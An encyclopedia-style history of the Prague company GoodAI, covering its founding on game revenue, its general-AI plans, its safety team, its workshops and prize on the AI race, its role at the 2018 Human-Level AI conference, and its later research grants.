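# GoodAI's place in AI safety and in the Czech and European AI community

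## What GoodAI set out to do

The game developer Marek Rosa founded the company GoodAI in Prague in 2014, with his own money, to build general AI. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can learn and carry out the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The AI products on sale at the time were narrow. In a 2016 Radio Prague interview, *GoodAI’s Marek Rosa Part 1*, Rosa gave self-driving cars, face recognition and chatbots as examples. Each works well in its own domain but can't apply what it learns there to another.

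The company also took an early interest in AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. It had a safety team by 2016, then ran workshops and a prize on the dangers of a race to build general AI, and hosted a large international conference in Prague in 2018. It later turned to games, autonomous drones and agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.

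### Money from games

Rosa had wanted to build AI since his teens and made games to pay for it. He explained in The Next Web's *Meet the man searching for an A.I. that will solve everything* (2015) that a market already existed for games but not for AI. His studio, Keen Software House, succeeded with Space Engineers, an open-world game about building things in space. Space Engineers and a companion title, Medieval Engineers, had together sold about 1.7 million copies by September 2015.

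Work on general AI began inside the studio in January 2014, with two developers. The team gave its first public talk in March 2015, at the Czech Technical University in Prague. The following month Rosa (2015), in *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment*, described a team of 15 and a plan to double it. On 7 July 2015 the project became a separate company in public, with the name GoodAI, as Rosa (2015), in *Announcing GoodAI*, told the studio's players. A year later the team had 30 researchers, according to Rosa (2016), in *GoodAI One Year Later*, the progress report of August 2016 that remains the fullest statement of the company's early plans. (The timeline on GoodAI's own website gives 20 for the same month. Rosa was also giving a figure of about 20 by February 2017, so the larger number may be a peak or a broader count.)

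Rosa paid for everything himself, which gave him time. In AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016), he spoke of "the luxury of being able to focus on basic research" without having to produce a product within a year or two. In April 2015 he had considered venture capital and selling shares to the public through crowdfunding, but called neither urgent, and he expected to earn royalties one day from products that used GoodAI's software. By August 2016 none of these had replaced his own money, and he had kept adding to the original $10 million and said he was prepared to keep at least that much in reserve.

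This freedom left GoodAI dependent on Rosa, who was chief executive of both companies and set GoodAI's direction. The money came from his game company, and in comments under the July 2015 announcement, several players complained that AI research was drawing money and attention away from an unfinished game they had already paid for. Rosa had tried to head off this complaint in April by writing that his game teams had more money than they could spend in years. Having no outside investors protected GoodAI from pressure to release premature products, but it also meant that nobody could hold the company to its promises, including those about safety.

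GoodAI saw the games as a place to train AI as well as a source of cash. It released Brain Simulator, a visual tool for designing artificial "brains", and planned to let players load their designs into the games and train characters by reward, punishment and imitation. Rosa told The Next Web that a game suited the "childhood" stages of an AI because its mistakes there would cost very little and could not hurt anyone.

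### How the AI was supposed to learn

Rosa later based much of his case for safety on his technical idea of intelligence. He saw intelligence as a tool for searching for solutions to problems. An agent with no experience has to search blindly. Each skill it acquires works as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that narrows the next search, and some skills also help it find further skills. A system that keeps accumulating skills this way gets better at improving itself.

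GoodAI's researchers would hand-code the few abilities the AI needed from the start. It would learn the rest in the School for AI, a simulated environment with a curriculum of tasks, each building on earlier ones. GoodAI planned two documents to organize the work. The framework would explain how the company understood intelligence and how to measure skills without assuming a particular AI design. The research roadmap would list the skills needed for human-level intelligence in the order an AI would have to acquire them.

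Publication took longer than planned. In December 2015, Rosa (2015) previewed the roadmap in *GoodAI* and promised it "in the coming weeks". In July 2016, he said it would take another two or three months. The first versions of the framework and roadmap came out on 3 November 2016. In *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review*, Rosa (2016) called them early work in progress and invited comments from scientists and the public.

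### From "when the time comes" to a safety team

Safety was a small part of GoodAI's first plans. In the April 2015 post, Rosa acknowledged that general AI carried some risks, which people would need to address carefully "when the time comes". The December preview described a first-stage system that would play simple games such as Pong, learn without erasing what it already knew, and make predictions. It left goal alignment, which Rosa explained as "safety, ethics", to future roadmaps, along with natural language, reasoning, creativity and curiosity.

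That ordering makes sense if alignment is another advanced ability to add once a system is clever enough to need it. Some of Rosa's readers doubted this from the beginning. One commenter on the July 2015 announcement linked to a paper on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's website and argued that a general AI could reprogram itself into something far more intelligent than people, so using one without careful thought about its motivations would be irresponsible. In April, another had asked about an AI that does something terrible because it follows its programming too far, rather than because it turns evil as in films. The commenter's example was an AI that locks people up to keep them safe. Rosa's replies in that discussion were brief. He wrote that cooperation always beats competition and that it was "too soon to speculate" about the dangers.

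By August 2016, GoodAI had an AI Safety team, one of its four working groups. The other three were building the learning system, designing its curriculum and writing the simulation software. Rosa asked the safety team to study a safe path for the company's technology and ways of reducing threats "to our team and humankind as a whole". The team was also to create an alliance of AI researchers committed to safe development and write what he called a futuristic roadmap.

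GoodAI planned the futuristic roadmap as a companion to the technical one. It would describe the long-term future GoodAI wanted, including its politics, economy, ethics and freedom, and how to get there while managing the risks. Rosa told AI Business that it was also a statement of openness, meant to build trust among AI developers. Much of this is closer to what people now call AI governance than to engineering. The brief contained no experiment or method for making a learning system safe, and Rosa did not report how many of the 30 researchers worked on the roadmap.

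### Fast and safe

In July 2015, Rosa said he personally wanted to reach the goal "as fast as possible". The August 2016 report gave GoodAI's mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible" and helping humanity. Rosa wanted to hurry because he thought the benefit would be large. He believed a general AI could improve itself and then cure diseases, explore space and make further inventions. In *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge*, Rosa (2017) wrote that every day without one was another day of struggle with problems it might solve.

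Safety testing takes time, which slows development. Rosa still thought speed and safety could go together, and he gave different reasons over the years, some stronger than others.

The earliest was that the system would start out weak. When a reader asked in April 2015 about Elon Musk's warnings, Rosa answered that GoodAI's system would have little power on its first day, and that its makers would see whether it was developing well or badly as it learned from dealing with people. This is reasonable for a system that grows slowly. But in the post above that comment, he had described a computer that redesigns itself repeatedly until, "in a very short period of time", its abilities are perhaps a million times greater than ours. If that happens, the makers have very little time to notice anything, and they may soon be unable to understand the system.

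Rosa's argument from the School for AI is better, because the method for building intelligence would also help make it safe. A curriculum would keep the AI away from areas that people already know to be useless or dangerous, and give GoodAI more control over which behaviours it learned and reused. Rosa argued in 2017 that this would help with value alignment, the problem of getting an AI to share human values. He had also told Radio Prague that an AI that understands the world much as people do is more likely to behave as they want. If this is right, careful teaching takes no extra time, since the AI needs the teaching anyway. It is unclear whether the lessons would last once the AI starts rewriting itself, which Rosa listed among his own open questions. He did not know how to keep a self-improving system on its intended path, ensure that it would not replace human purposes with goals nobody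 had predicted, or pause or stop the process once it had begun.

Rosa also thought it mattered who developed general AI first, because it "will have the values of its creator", as he told the technology magazine Red Herring in about August 2017. He therefore thought the best way to keep it out of a villain's hands was for well-meaning developers to pursue the research and the safety work together, and to delay only for a good reason. But any developer who trusts its own intentions can reason this way, and if several do, the result is a race. In the same interview, Rosa worried that companies intent on being first would neglect safety, and he warned that competition might tempt developers, including GoodAI, to deploy a powerful system before properly testing its safety and values. His argument also assumes that a maker's good intentions will produce good values in the machine, and he said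 the right algorithms for that were still missing.

Rosa's case for compatibility depended heavily on research nobody had done yet, and on developers cooperating despite having reasons to compete. He also argued for cooperation to AI Business, saying that only a few companies were aiming at general AI, which gave them an opportunity to work together. GoodAI tried to involve other people through its next two projects.

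### An institute and a prize fund

In the August 2016 report, Rosa was still "entertaining the idea" of an independent institute to study AI roadmaps. GoodAI's staff introduced such an institute, the AI Roadmap Institute, on 8 December 2016 in Barcelona, at a workshop of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences.

GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* described the institute's purpose as "accelerating the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence" by mapping and comparing roadmaps. Some roadmaps were research plans for reaching general AI, while others dealt with keeping humanity safe and with the years after general AI arrives. Research groups use different terms for similar ideas, so the institute would first translate their plans into a common vocabulary. It could then show where the plans agreed, where they diverged, and which problems nobody was working on.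 In a 2016 conference abstract, Rosa promised that the main result would be a single visual summary, constantly updated and open to contributions from any scientist.

The institute's staffing suggests it was closer to a GoodAI project with outside advisers, although Rosa called it independent. GoodAI's team list shows Rosa as founder and Jan Feyereisl, a senior research scientist at GoodAI, as executive director, and six of the seven members are listed with GoodAI posts. The five collaborators and advisers came from elsewhere, including Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València. The institute's early programme had the same double aim as the company's mission. GoodAI's list of events for May 2017 includes a session in Berlin on how to get to general AI fast and, 18 days later, a workshop in Prague on how to avoid a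 race.

GoodAI launched the General AI Challenge, a prize competition, on 15 February 2017. Rosa announced in *First round of General AI Challenge just launched* (2017) that GoodAI had allocated $5 million for prizes, to be paid over several years and rounds. The first round offered $50,000. Rosa wanted outsiders to work on problems that GoodAI considered milestones towards general AI, to speed up the search and widen the range of approaches. He also hoped to find people to hire.

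Entrants had six months to build an agent that could learn gradually. GoodAI, a company of 20 or 30 people, supplied training tasks and would then test the agents on secret tasks to see how efficiently they learned new skills and whether they forgot old ones. The task design drew on work by researchers at Facebook, two of whom, Tomas Mikolov and Marco Baroni, were involved in the competition, as Quartz reported on launch day. The advisory board had members from New York University and Nvidia. The opening round tested learning ability and left safety to the next round.

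### The early goals

Several of these plans were definite enough to check. The deadline for general AI is the hardest to check, because Rosa never quite committed himself to one. The phrase "within as little as 10 years" is the interviewer's, from the introduction to the 2016 radio interview. Rosa's own wording in April 2015 was "10+ years". In 2016 he set up a countdown clock in GoodAI's office, and on 18 February 2017 he reported that it showed 3,482 days to general AI, which gives a date of about 1 September 2026. Yet in the same article he wrote that he did not know, and that it might take 3 years or 30. It is fairer to treat the ten years as a target than as a forecast.

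GoodAI's promise to avoid narrow AI was firmer. *Reflections on AI and the Long-term Vision* (2016) committed the company to general AI over narrow uses, arguing that a general solution is often easier to find than a specific one. But GoodAI had commercial aims from the start. Its goals in April 2015 included finding short-term business uses, and by August 2016 it had set up GoodAI Consulting, which offered clients "exclusive and preferential access" to the core team and its results. The company planned to do such work alongside its research, without displacing it.

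The goals to hold GoodAI to are these:

- General AI by about 2025 or 2026.
- A public research roadmap and framework. GoodAI met this one in November 2016, at least with first versions.
- A lasting safety team, and a futuristic roadmap written by it.
- An alliance of AI researchers committed to safe development.
- A roadmap institute independent of GoodAI, with an up-to-date comparison of the field's plans.
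- $5 million paid out in prizes.
- No drift from general AI into narrow applications.

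## Work on the AI race and ties to safety organizations

GoodAI's safety team and the AI Roadmap Institute concentrated on the AI race, in which developers compete to build powerful AI first. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) explained why such a race would be dangerous. They expected the abilities of the first general AI to grow exponentially, so that nobody could catch up with its owner. If only first place is worth anything, developers have a reason to neglect safety work, which is slow and tedious and could make them lose.

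Gordon Worley, an AI safety researcher who won one of GoodAI's prizes in 2018, put numbers on the problem. Worley, in *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, imagined two companies that each spend $1 trillion on building general AI, for a market worth $4 trillion. If one finishes first, it takes the whole market and makes a profit of $3 trillion, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, they split the market and make $1 trillion each. They could agree to tie and use the extra time for safety, but either could then race in secret. One company's profit depends on both choices:

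| | The other company cooperates | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | $1 trillion | −$1 trillion |
| It races | $3 trillion | $1 trillion |

In the table, a company earns $2 trillion more by racing than by cooperating, whatever the other company does. Two companies that both race earn as much as two that both cooperate, so on these numbers neither loses money because they both raced. The table leaves out the harm an unsafe AI could do to everyone else, which Worley argued the companies can also ignore unless somebody makes them pay for it.

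### Prague: mapping the race

Six people met at GoodAI's office on 29 May 2017 to look for ways out of the AI race. Four worked for GoodAI, and the others were Martin Holec of Masaryk University in Brno and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival. *Avoiding the Precipice* lists all six as authors.

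The group mapped possible futures in two ways. The first was a simple vertical timeline of the period before general AI exists. For each stage, the group listed the people and organizations involved, what they might do, and the most important risks.

The second was a branching map, which GoodAI had drawn before the workshop. It starts just after a company, called C1, becomes the first to build a general AI. Each point on the map is a state of the world, and each line leading from it is a decision by C1, a government, a rogue developer or someone else. Traffic-light colours mark how good or bad the outcomes are. Unlike a timeline, a map like this can show where a single decision changes the result. But the group offered only "a few vivid examples" of possible futures, so the map doesn't show which of them are likely.

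Uncertainty about when general AI would arrive made the mapping harder. Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested planning around odds instead of a fixed date, for example a 25% chance that it arrives within 15 years and a 75% chance that it takes between 15 and 400 years. They also worried that if developers and safety researchers keep announcing an AI that doesn't arrive, people may stop believing them and underestimate the danger when it is real.

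Most of their remedies were forms of cooperation. Developers and safety researchers would build trust by first working together where little money was at stake, such as on joint training. Alliances would stay open to newcomers, who could join gradually. The most original proposal was "a kind of 'AI safety helpline'", where anyone building AI could get free, anonymous help from safety researchers without revealing what they were working on.

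The helpline would remove an obstacle, since a secretive company may avoid asking for safety advice if doing so would reveal its plans. It would do less about the race itself, because following the advice takes time that a racing company doesn't want to lose. Nobody could check whether an anonymous caller had followed the advice.

The group acknowledged that some kinds of cooperation might make AI less safe, citing *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that model, the danger increases when teams know more about each other's progress. This is awkward for GoodAI, which relied heavily on openness to build trust. Sharing safety methods may well help, but the race could get worse if teams also reveal how close they are to winning.

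### Tokyo: from avoiding the race to managing it

The second workshop, held in Tokyo on 13 October 2017 at the office of the Japanese AI company Araya, drew a wider group of fourteen people, only two of them from GoodAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned, and two others linked to CSER also came: Shahar Avin, a researcher there, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, who is also linked to the Future of Life Institute. Stephen Cave came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also in Cambridge. The rest included researchers from Japan, China and Slovakia and a journalist from *Scientific American*.

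Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, all of GoodAI, wrote the account of the meeting. The Prague group had asked how to avoid a race, but some of the discussion in Tokyo was about whether a race was a bad thing. Competition can focus people's efforts and bring out the best solutions, and too much compromise can produce a plan that nobody wanted and that is too weak to matter. Rosa and colleagues concluded that it might be better to "manage or guide" the race than to avoid it.

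They described two kinds of AI race, and how far it makes sense to manage a race depends on which kind it is. In a winner-takes-all race, one developer ends up years ahead of everyone else, much as Britain, with 40 million people, used its technological lead to build an empire covering about a quarter of the world's land and population by 1900. In the other kind, several developers advance gradually at about the same level, like the Soviet Union and the United States in the early space race. The second kind can plausibly be managed because rivals can watch each other, correct mistakes and bargain, while a winner-takes-all race may leave no later chance to correct mistakes.

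Rosa and colleagues thought the AI race was still gradual in 2017, with developers competing over narrow AI and the people who could build it. They worked on the assumption that a widely recognized winner-takes-all race towards self-improving AI would begin at some point, "possibly 15 years" away. They also listed counter-assumptions, including that general AI might be made of many narrow systems, with different owners controlling different parts. They wanted to keep the future from becoming winner-takes-all, so that a developer could accept coming second. One idea was for developers to agree on rules while imagining that they would not win.

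They also accepted that good intentions don't prevent a race. Their first example of a motive for racing was wanting to build transformative AI as fast as possible to help humanity, which is almost word for word GoodAI's mission. They did not conclude that GoodAI might be contributing to the race.

One of the account's two warnings about how society might respond concerned fear. Rosa and colleagues believed that people were a greater risk than AI "at the moment" and that fearmongering in the media could only damage the discussion. But it was hard to ask journalists not to alarm anyone while GoodAI itself was telling the public that the stakes included human survival. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, published a month before the Tokyo account, its staff had compared general AI to Pandora's box.

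The other warning was that if regulation goes too far for the companies it covers to accept, some may ignore it and risk the penalty. Rosa and colleagues compared this to a total ban on alcohol or gambling, which can push the activity into illegal markets. They granted that well-designed rules can reduce the worst effects. The argument is reasonable, though it came from a company that would have had to obey the rules.

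In 2018, GoodAI took the subject to a more political audience at a workshop in Berlin, where its staff met people from Microsoft, the news agency Reuters and the German armed forces' planning office (GoodAI, *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin*, 2018). The Aspen Institute Germany and the Estonian Embassy helped organize the workshop.

### A prize for solving the race

Both workshops also helped prepare a public competition. On 18 January 2018 GoodAI opened "Solving the AI Race", the second round of its General AI Challenge. Entrants had four months to propose a policy, a strategy or a way of analysing the race. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, the round drew 194 registrations from 41 countries and received 59 submissions.

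GoodAI's staff read the submissions and passed an anonymized shortlist to five judges, whom the company named in GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists*. Rosa was one. The others were Roman Yampolskiy, already an adviser to the AI Roadmap Institute; Danit Gal of Keio University, who had been at the Tokyo workshop; Virginia Dignum of TU Delft; and Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at Zeroth.ai. They scored each entry from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

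- Impact: how far it could improve the chances of a good future for humanity.
- Feasibility: how practical it would be to carry out.
- Acceptance: how likely the people and organizations involved would be to agree to it.
- Integrity: how ethical it was, including whether it put anyone at a disadvantage.
- Novelty: whether anyone had suggested it before.

GoodAI had planned a separate prize for "business acceptance", with industry leaders judging the ten best submissions. That would have been a useful test, because a plan to stop a race fails if the companies in the race reject it. Instead, a single panel made all the awards and had to estimate acceptance itself.

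Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, announced six prizes worth $15,000 in total. Three entries won $3,000 each: one by Kesavan Athimoolam, one by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, and one by Ehrik Aldana. David Klimek, Gordon Worley, and the pair Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho won $2,000 each. (On GoodAI's *Round results* page, Klimek now appears among the $3,000 winners as well, above a biography that belongs to Denkenberger. Seven prizes would have cost $18,000, so the extra entry is a mistake.)

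GoodAI wanted to bring in people from outside the small AI safety community, and it partly succeeded. Klimek was a business consultant, and Stuttard was a screenwriter and novelist living in Prague. But Turchin, Denkenberger and Worley already worked on existential risk.

Worley's entry proposed a self-regulatory organization, a voluntary body like those through which doctors, lawyers and advertisers police their own professions. It could inspect companies to show each that the other was cooperating, arrange for them to share discoveries, and write contracts with penalties for racing. In the game above, racing is worth an extra $2 trillion, so the penalties would have to exceed that, and no professional body has ever had the power to impose penalties that large. Worley accepted that governments might have to enforce some of the measures, and that the organization might have to work with a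 body such as the United Nations because armies could be racing too. He also listed ways it could backfire, for example by making people think more was being done about safety than was. The proposal is most convincing as an account of what any solution would have to achieve.

Turchin and Denkenberger started from a different gap. Most safety proposals are local, meaning that they explain how to make one particular AI safe. They don't prevent someone else from building a dangerous one. A global solution has to cover every AI on Earth, and the authors sorted the global solutions by how many AIs there would be:

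- None, because a ban or something else prevents general AI.
- One, which stops anyone from creating others.
- Many, which keep each other in check.
- AIs that people are part of, for instance through brain implants.

In the published version, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) rejected the first option as unethical, because of the benefits people would lose, and as unworkable given the pressure to build AI. They preferred approaches that could spread from one developer to the whole world, such as selling AI safety as a service, the way companies now sell antivirus software. This resembles the Prague helpline, except that users would pay. The classification is useful for finding gaps in a safety plan, but it is much weaker on how to get from the present to any of these futures.

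Aldana's essay on competition between countries, *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (Yale Review of International Studies, 2018), used several game theory models to examine when states would cooperate on AI and when they would break an agreement. The idea came from a seminar on the global politics of AI taught by his adviser, Allan Dafoe. GoodAI rewarded this work, but there is no sign that the company prompted it.

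Yampolskiy invited the winners to submit their papers to a journal issue he was editing. The resulting volume, *Artificial Superintelligence* (Yampolskiy and Duettmann, 2020), has ten articles. The only one from the prize is Turchin and Denkenberger's, with Brian Patrick Green as a third author. Worley seems to have written his paper for the same issue, since he refers to other articles in "this special issue", but it came out as a preprint in October 2018. Neither paper mentions GoodAI in its funding note or acknowledgements. Another article in the volume, on teaching software in schools, cites Turchin and colleagues in a list of researchers who have studied AI coordination, but doesn't use their classification.

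The judges thought none of the submissions was a complete and robust solution. Rosa said the next round would probably set concrete targets and test whether solutions held up. GoodAI's results page shows no third round.

### Links with safety organizations

By 2018, GoodAI knew many of the people working on AI risk. Its links with them varied in kind, and some involved much more work than others.

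GoodAI wrote papers with a few of these organizations, including the Prague report with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, also co-wrote Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which came out of a 2018 meeting on coordination between AI developers and between great powers. The paper lists people from some of the field's main organizations, including CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

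Yampolskiy advised the institute, judged the prize, offered the winners a place to publish and joined the race panel at GoodAI's 2018 conference, so much of GoodAI's connection to academic safety research ran through him. Most other links were appearances at the same workshops and panels. There is no sign that GoodAI funded any of these organizations or received money from them, although some of the prize money went to people in the field.

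No technical safety research by GoodAI is known to have come out of this work. This is surprising because *Avoiding the Precipice*, written by GoodAI's own staff, had argued that hands-on safety research "with working prototypes" would achieve more than theory alone. GoodAI was well placed to do such research, since it was already building learning agents.

There is also no trace of the alliance of safety-minded AI researchers that Rosa asked the safety team to create in 2016. After the Tokyo workshop, he and his colleagues still listed "What is the incentive to enter and stay in an alliance?" among their open questions. Judging by Worley's table, the question was hard to answer because an alliance without penalties doesn't reduce the reward for racing. GoodAI had no means of imposing penalties.

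### How outside researchers classified GoodAI

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilization, twice surveyed the projects trying to build general AI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely and found 72.

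In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues classified GoodAI as a medium-sized private company that was "active" on safety. They described its goals as humanitarian and "intellectualist", meaning to benefit people and advance knowledge, and noted no changes to its classification since 2017. Most of the 72 projects they surveyed were not active on safety, and some openly dismissed the subject. DeepMind and OpenAI, both far larger companies, also stated humanitarian goals and worked on safety.

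But the bar for this rating was low. A project counted as engaged with safety if it tried to make its own AI safe or merely said that it supported safety work elsewhere. For GoodAI, the evidence was the company's statement that it had a safety team led by Marek Havrda, a list of answers to common questions on its website, and a post about the AI race. AERA, a project in Iceland, received the same rating for research on keeping an AI safe while it improves itself. The survey is good evidence that GoodAI took a public position on safety when most projects did not. It says little about results, since Fitzgerald and colleagues relied on published information. (Rosa and Afanasjeva also commented on drafts of the 2020 survey.)

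GoodAI's aims have a long-standing tension. On its website, the company promised to develop general AI "as fast as possible" but also wrote that building it "is not a race".

### Resilience instead of restriction

Rosa later emphasized resilience. GoodAI's 2024 manifesto for a "resilient civilization" argued against banning or over-regulating AI. In the current biography on his blog, Rosa describes his long-term plan as making civilization "stronger, greater, and more resilient" and lists games, AI characters and swarms of autonomous drones as his current work. The biography does not mention AI safety or the AI race.

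The worry about heavy regulation and the best argument for this position both date back to Tokyo. In 2017, Rosa and colleagues asked how anyone could guarantee a safe future if some developers were unknown or refused to cooperate, and they had no answer. A ban restrains only the developers who obey it. If somebody is likely to build dangerous AI whatever the law says, society needs to be able to withstand the damage, and careful developers who have stopped work can't help it do so.

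The main objection to resilience comes from GoodAI's own early work. Resilience means recovering after something has gone wrong, but GoodAI initially feared that the first general AI might leave no chance to recover, so it wanted its work on the race to be "preventative, rather than a curative effort". Resilience is a good response to cyberattacks, accidents and other harms that a society can survive and learn from, but a poor one to a permanent loss of control. In any case, a country can strengthen its defences and regulate AI developers at the same time.

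## GoodAI in the Prague, Czech and European AI community

GoodAI reached its largest audience on AI safety in August 2018, when it was the local host of a conference on human-level AI in Prague. It used the public part of the programme to discuss the AI race with people who were trying to build general AI.

### The Human-Level AI conference

The Human-Level AI Conference (HLAI 2018) ran from 22 to 25 August and brought together three existing meetings: AGI, on artificial general intelligence; BICA, on biologically inspired AI designs; and NeSy, on combining neural networks with logical rules. More than 500 people attended, and the programme featured over 40 experts.

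GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* credits Tarek Besold with creating the joint conference and serving as its general chair. Each of the three meetings kept its own chair, and the AGI meeting had been part of one earlier event of this kind. GoodAI's staff handled the local work, including volunteers, press, finance and computing, on a non-profit basis. The partners included Facebook, Microsoft, the City of Prague and the Czech Technical University (CTU).

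GoodAI sometimes described its role less modestly. Rosa (2018), in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, wrote that the conference "was organised by the team at GoodAI", though he also thanked Besold as chair. Olga Afanasjeva, who led the work at GoodAI, more accurately spoke only of co-hosting in her interview with Velinger (2018) for Charles University, *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*.

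GoodAI itself added two panels and the Future of AI Track, two days of talks for a wider public. One panel discussed investment in general AI and innovation policy. The other discussed the AI race and its effects on society, with finalists from GoodAI's race prize among the speakers. Several speakers on the public track already knew the company or worked with it later. Ryota Kanai ran Araya, which hosted the Tokyo workshop on the race. Tomas Mikolov, then at Facebook, had been involved in the General AI Challenge and later received GoodAI's first research grant.

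Afanasjeva told Velinger that, halfway through the conference, more than 40% of the attendees who had answered GoodAI's online survey expected general AI within five to ten years. People who travel to a conference on human-level AI are more likely than most researchers to think it is close, so the figure is a poor guide to opinion in the field. GoodAI treated the survey as practice for a global one.

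At a press briefing before the conference, GoodAI's staff presented safety as one of the main disputes about general AI, according to the Czech paper Technický týdeník. Jan Romportl, a conference guest from AI Startup Incubator, also ran Prague's AI Safety Meetup. He told the journalists that intelligence and values are completely independent, so nobody can guarantee that a general AI will be friendly to people. He still thought humanity should take the risk, because general AI might be the only way to solve its global existential problems.

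Afanasjeva was more reassuring. She recommended testing an unfinished AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect the outside world, and having an emergency off switch. But she thought it was more important to make the design safe from the start and teach the AI human values. Rosa had made the same argument for the School for AI, and neither of them explained how the teaching would work.

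### A safety researcher in the audience

Gordon Worley, the prizewinner who had proposed a self-regulatory organization, spoke on the race panel. He wrote in his *HLAI 2018 Field Report* that he had enjoyed the conference tremendously but still found the attendees' work threatening. He had taken many notes on the technical talks but kept them private because publishing them might speed up the development of general AI. He shared only general impressions that he thought had less than a 5% chance of giving anyone a dangerous idea.

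Worley got the impression that nearly everyone there thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, lacked something essential for general AI. Worley found this comforting because it suggested that general AI was further away than recent successes made it feel. But GoodAI itself later turned to language models, which are deep learning systems.

Worley was more worried about attitudes. Many researchers told him that general AI needed no more caution than any other engineering project. Another asked him whether to publish an idea that might move AI in a dangerous direction, keep it secret, or do something else with it. Worley suggested the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He concluded that even researchers who notice a danger have no standard procedure to follow, and he proposed that a trusted safety organization set one up and receive such ideas.

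One reader of the proposal pointed out that almost all AI research does more for general AI than for long-term safety, so it is hard to say which research counts as dangerous. Another asked what would happen after a researcher reported an idea, and Worley admitted he wasn't sure.

A reply signed "Marek" agreed that many researchers ignored safety. Rosa probably wrote it, although Marek Havrda had also worked on the conference. The writer thought these researchers hadn't spent enough time on the subject, and he had noticed that it was possible to "turn" them once they learned more. He did not address the question of dangerous research. In his own account, Rosa mentioned that people at the conference had discussed whether to publish "an evil AI". GoodAI had therefore allowed public discussion of the problem but had not adopted a procedure for it.

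### The summer school and the safety camp

Two other AI safety events took place in Prague in 2018, and GoodAI ran neither. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School was much like an academic summer school, with talks and a structured programme. The AI Safety Camp was for people who wanted to start doing research. Small teams prepared online for seven weeks, then met from 4 to 14 October to work on a project.

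The Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) counts both among its own past projects. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and some of its members consider AI one of the largest risks to humanity. The association started in 2016 among local readers of the website LessWrong. Its organizers saw Prague as cheap and easy to reach from much of Europe, which made it a good place for events regardless of GoodAI's activities there.

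GoodAI doesn't appear among the camp's expected funders either. Attendance was free, and the organizers were counting on a private donor, money left over from an earlier camp and an application to an effective altruism grant fund.

Prague therefore had two groups concerned with general AI and its risks. They met at events such as HLAI, but GoodAI dealt mostly with relations between developers, while the summer school taught technical alignment. The sixth summer school took place in July 2026.

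### Support for prg.ai

GoodAI also played a smaller part than the founders in prg.ai, the city's main AI initiative. CTU, Charles University, the Czech Academy of Sciences and the City of Prague launched it on 16 May 2019 to make Prague a European centre of AI. GoodAI's *Launch of prg.ai* (2019) names these four as founders and GoodAI as one of the supporters. CTU in Prague (2019) lists the same four founders and does not mention GoodAI.

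At the launch, CTU professor Michal Pěchouček presented the initiative's five-year targets: 5,000 AI jobs in Prague, at least 500 new AI graduates a year in the country and 50 new AI companies a year. Havrda, speaking for GoodAI, described its international work and said that Prague was well placed to join "the global conversations on AI safety and ethics". Speakers from the companies Avast and Bulletproof AI discussed security and commercial uses.

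In 2020, CTU's institute for informatics and robotics (CIIRC) described GoodAI and the university as both "part of" prg.ai in *Tomáš Mikolov awarded GoodAI grant for exploring how novel behaviors arise*, which suggests a continuing partnership. There is no record of GoodAI paying a specific sum to prg.ai or running a programme for it, so "supporter" remains the best description.

Rosa's plans also only partly fitted the idea of a Prague hub. In *Marek Rosa*, Barbora Bromová's November 2022 interview for prg.ai, he said that he had never considered founding GoodAI in another country. But he also said that few people in Prague had the very specific experience he now needed, and that he was thinking of opening a branch in the United States or Canada. He thought Czech AI research was in good shape but wanted scientists to take more risks and do more fundamental work. The prg.ai initiative was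 meanwhile promising help for companies and startups.

### Grants for researchers elsewhere

GoodAI reached specialists it couldn't hire by funding them where they already worked. On 10 August 2020, it announced a $300,000 fund, GoodAI Grants, at a private workshop held mostly online. Over 60 people took part during the week, including speakers from Google Brain, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIT, and GoodAI later counted 19 talks. Rosa told Bromová that researchers are often committed to academic careers or other long projects, and that a grant was the easiest arrangement for both sides.

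The first grant stayed in Prague. Mikolov, who had moved from Facebook to CTU, received $24,000 for his group to study how new behaviour arises in AI agents. The plan was to put agents in virtual mazes and reward those that reached new places or behaved differently from the rest of the population. Most of the later recipients that GoodAI publicized worked abroad:

| Recipient | Institution | Subject |
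|---|---|---|
| Lisa Soros | Cross Labs, Japan | A simulated world in which agents set their own goals |
| Martin Biehl | Araya, Japan | The mathematics of groups of agents with several goals |
| Ferran Alet | MIT, United States | Solving new tasks by recombining small trained modules |
| Deepak Pathak | Carnegie Mellon, United States | Curiosity as a way of learning to handle new situations |
| Wendelin Böhmer's department | TU Delft, Netherlands | Processors for research, including work on unfamiliar tasks |

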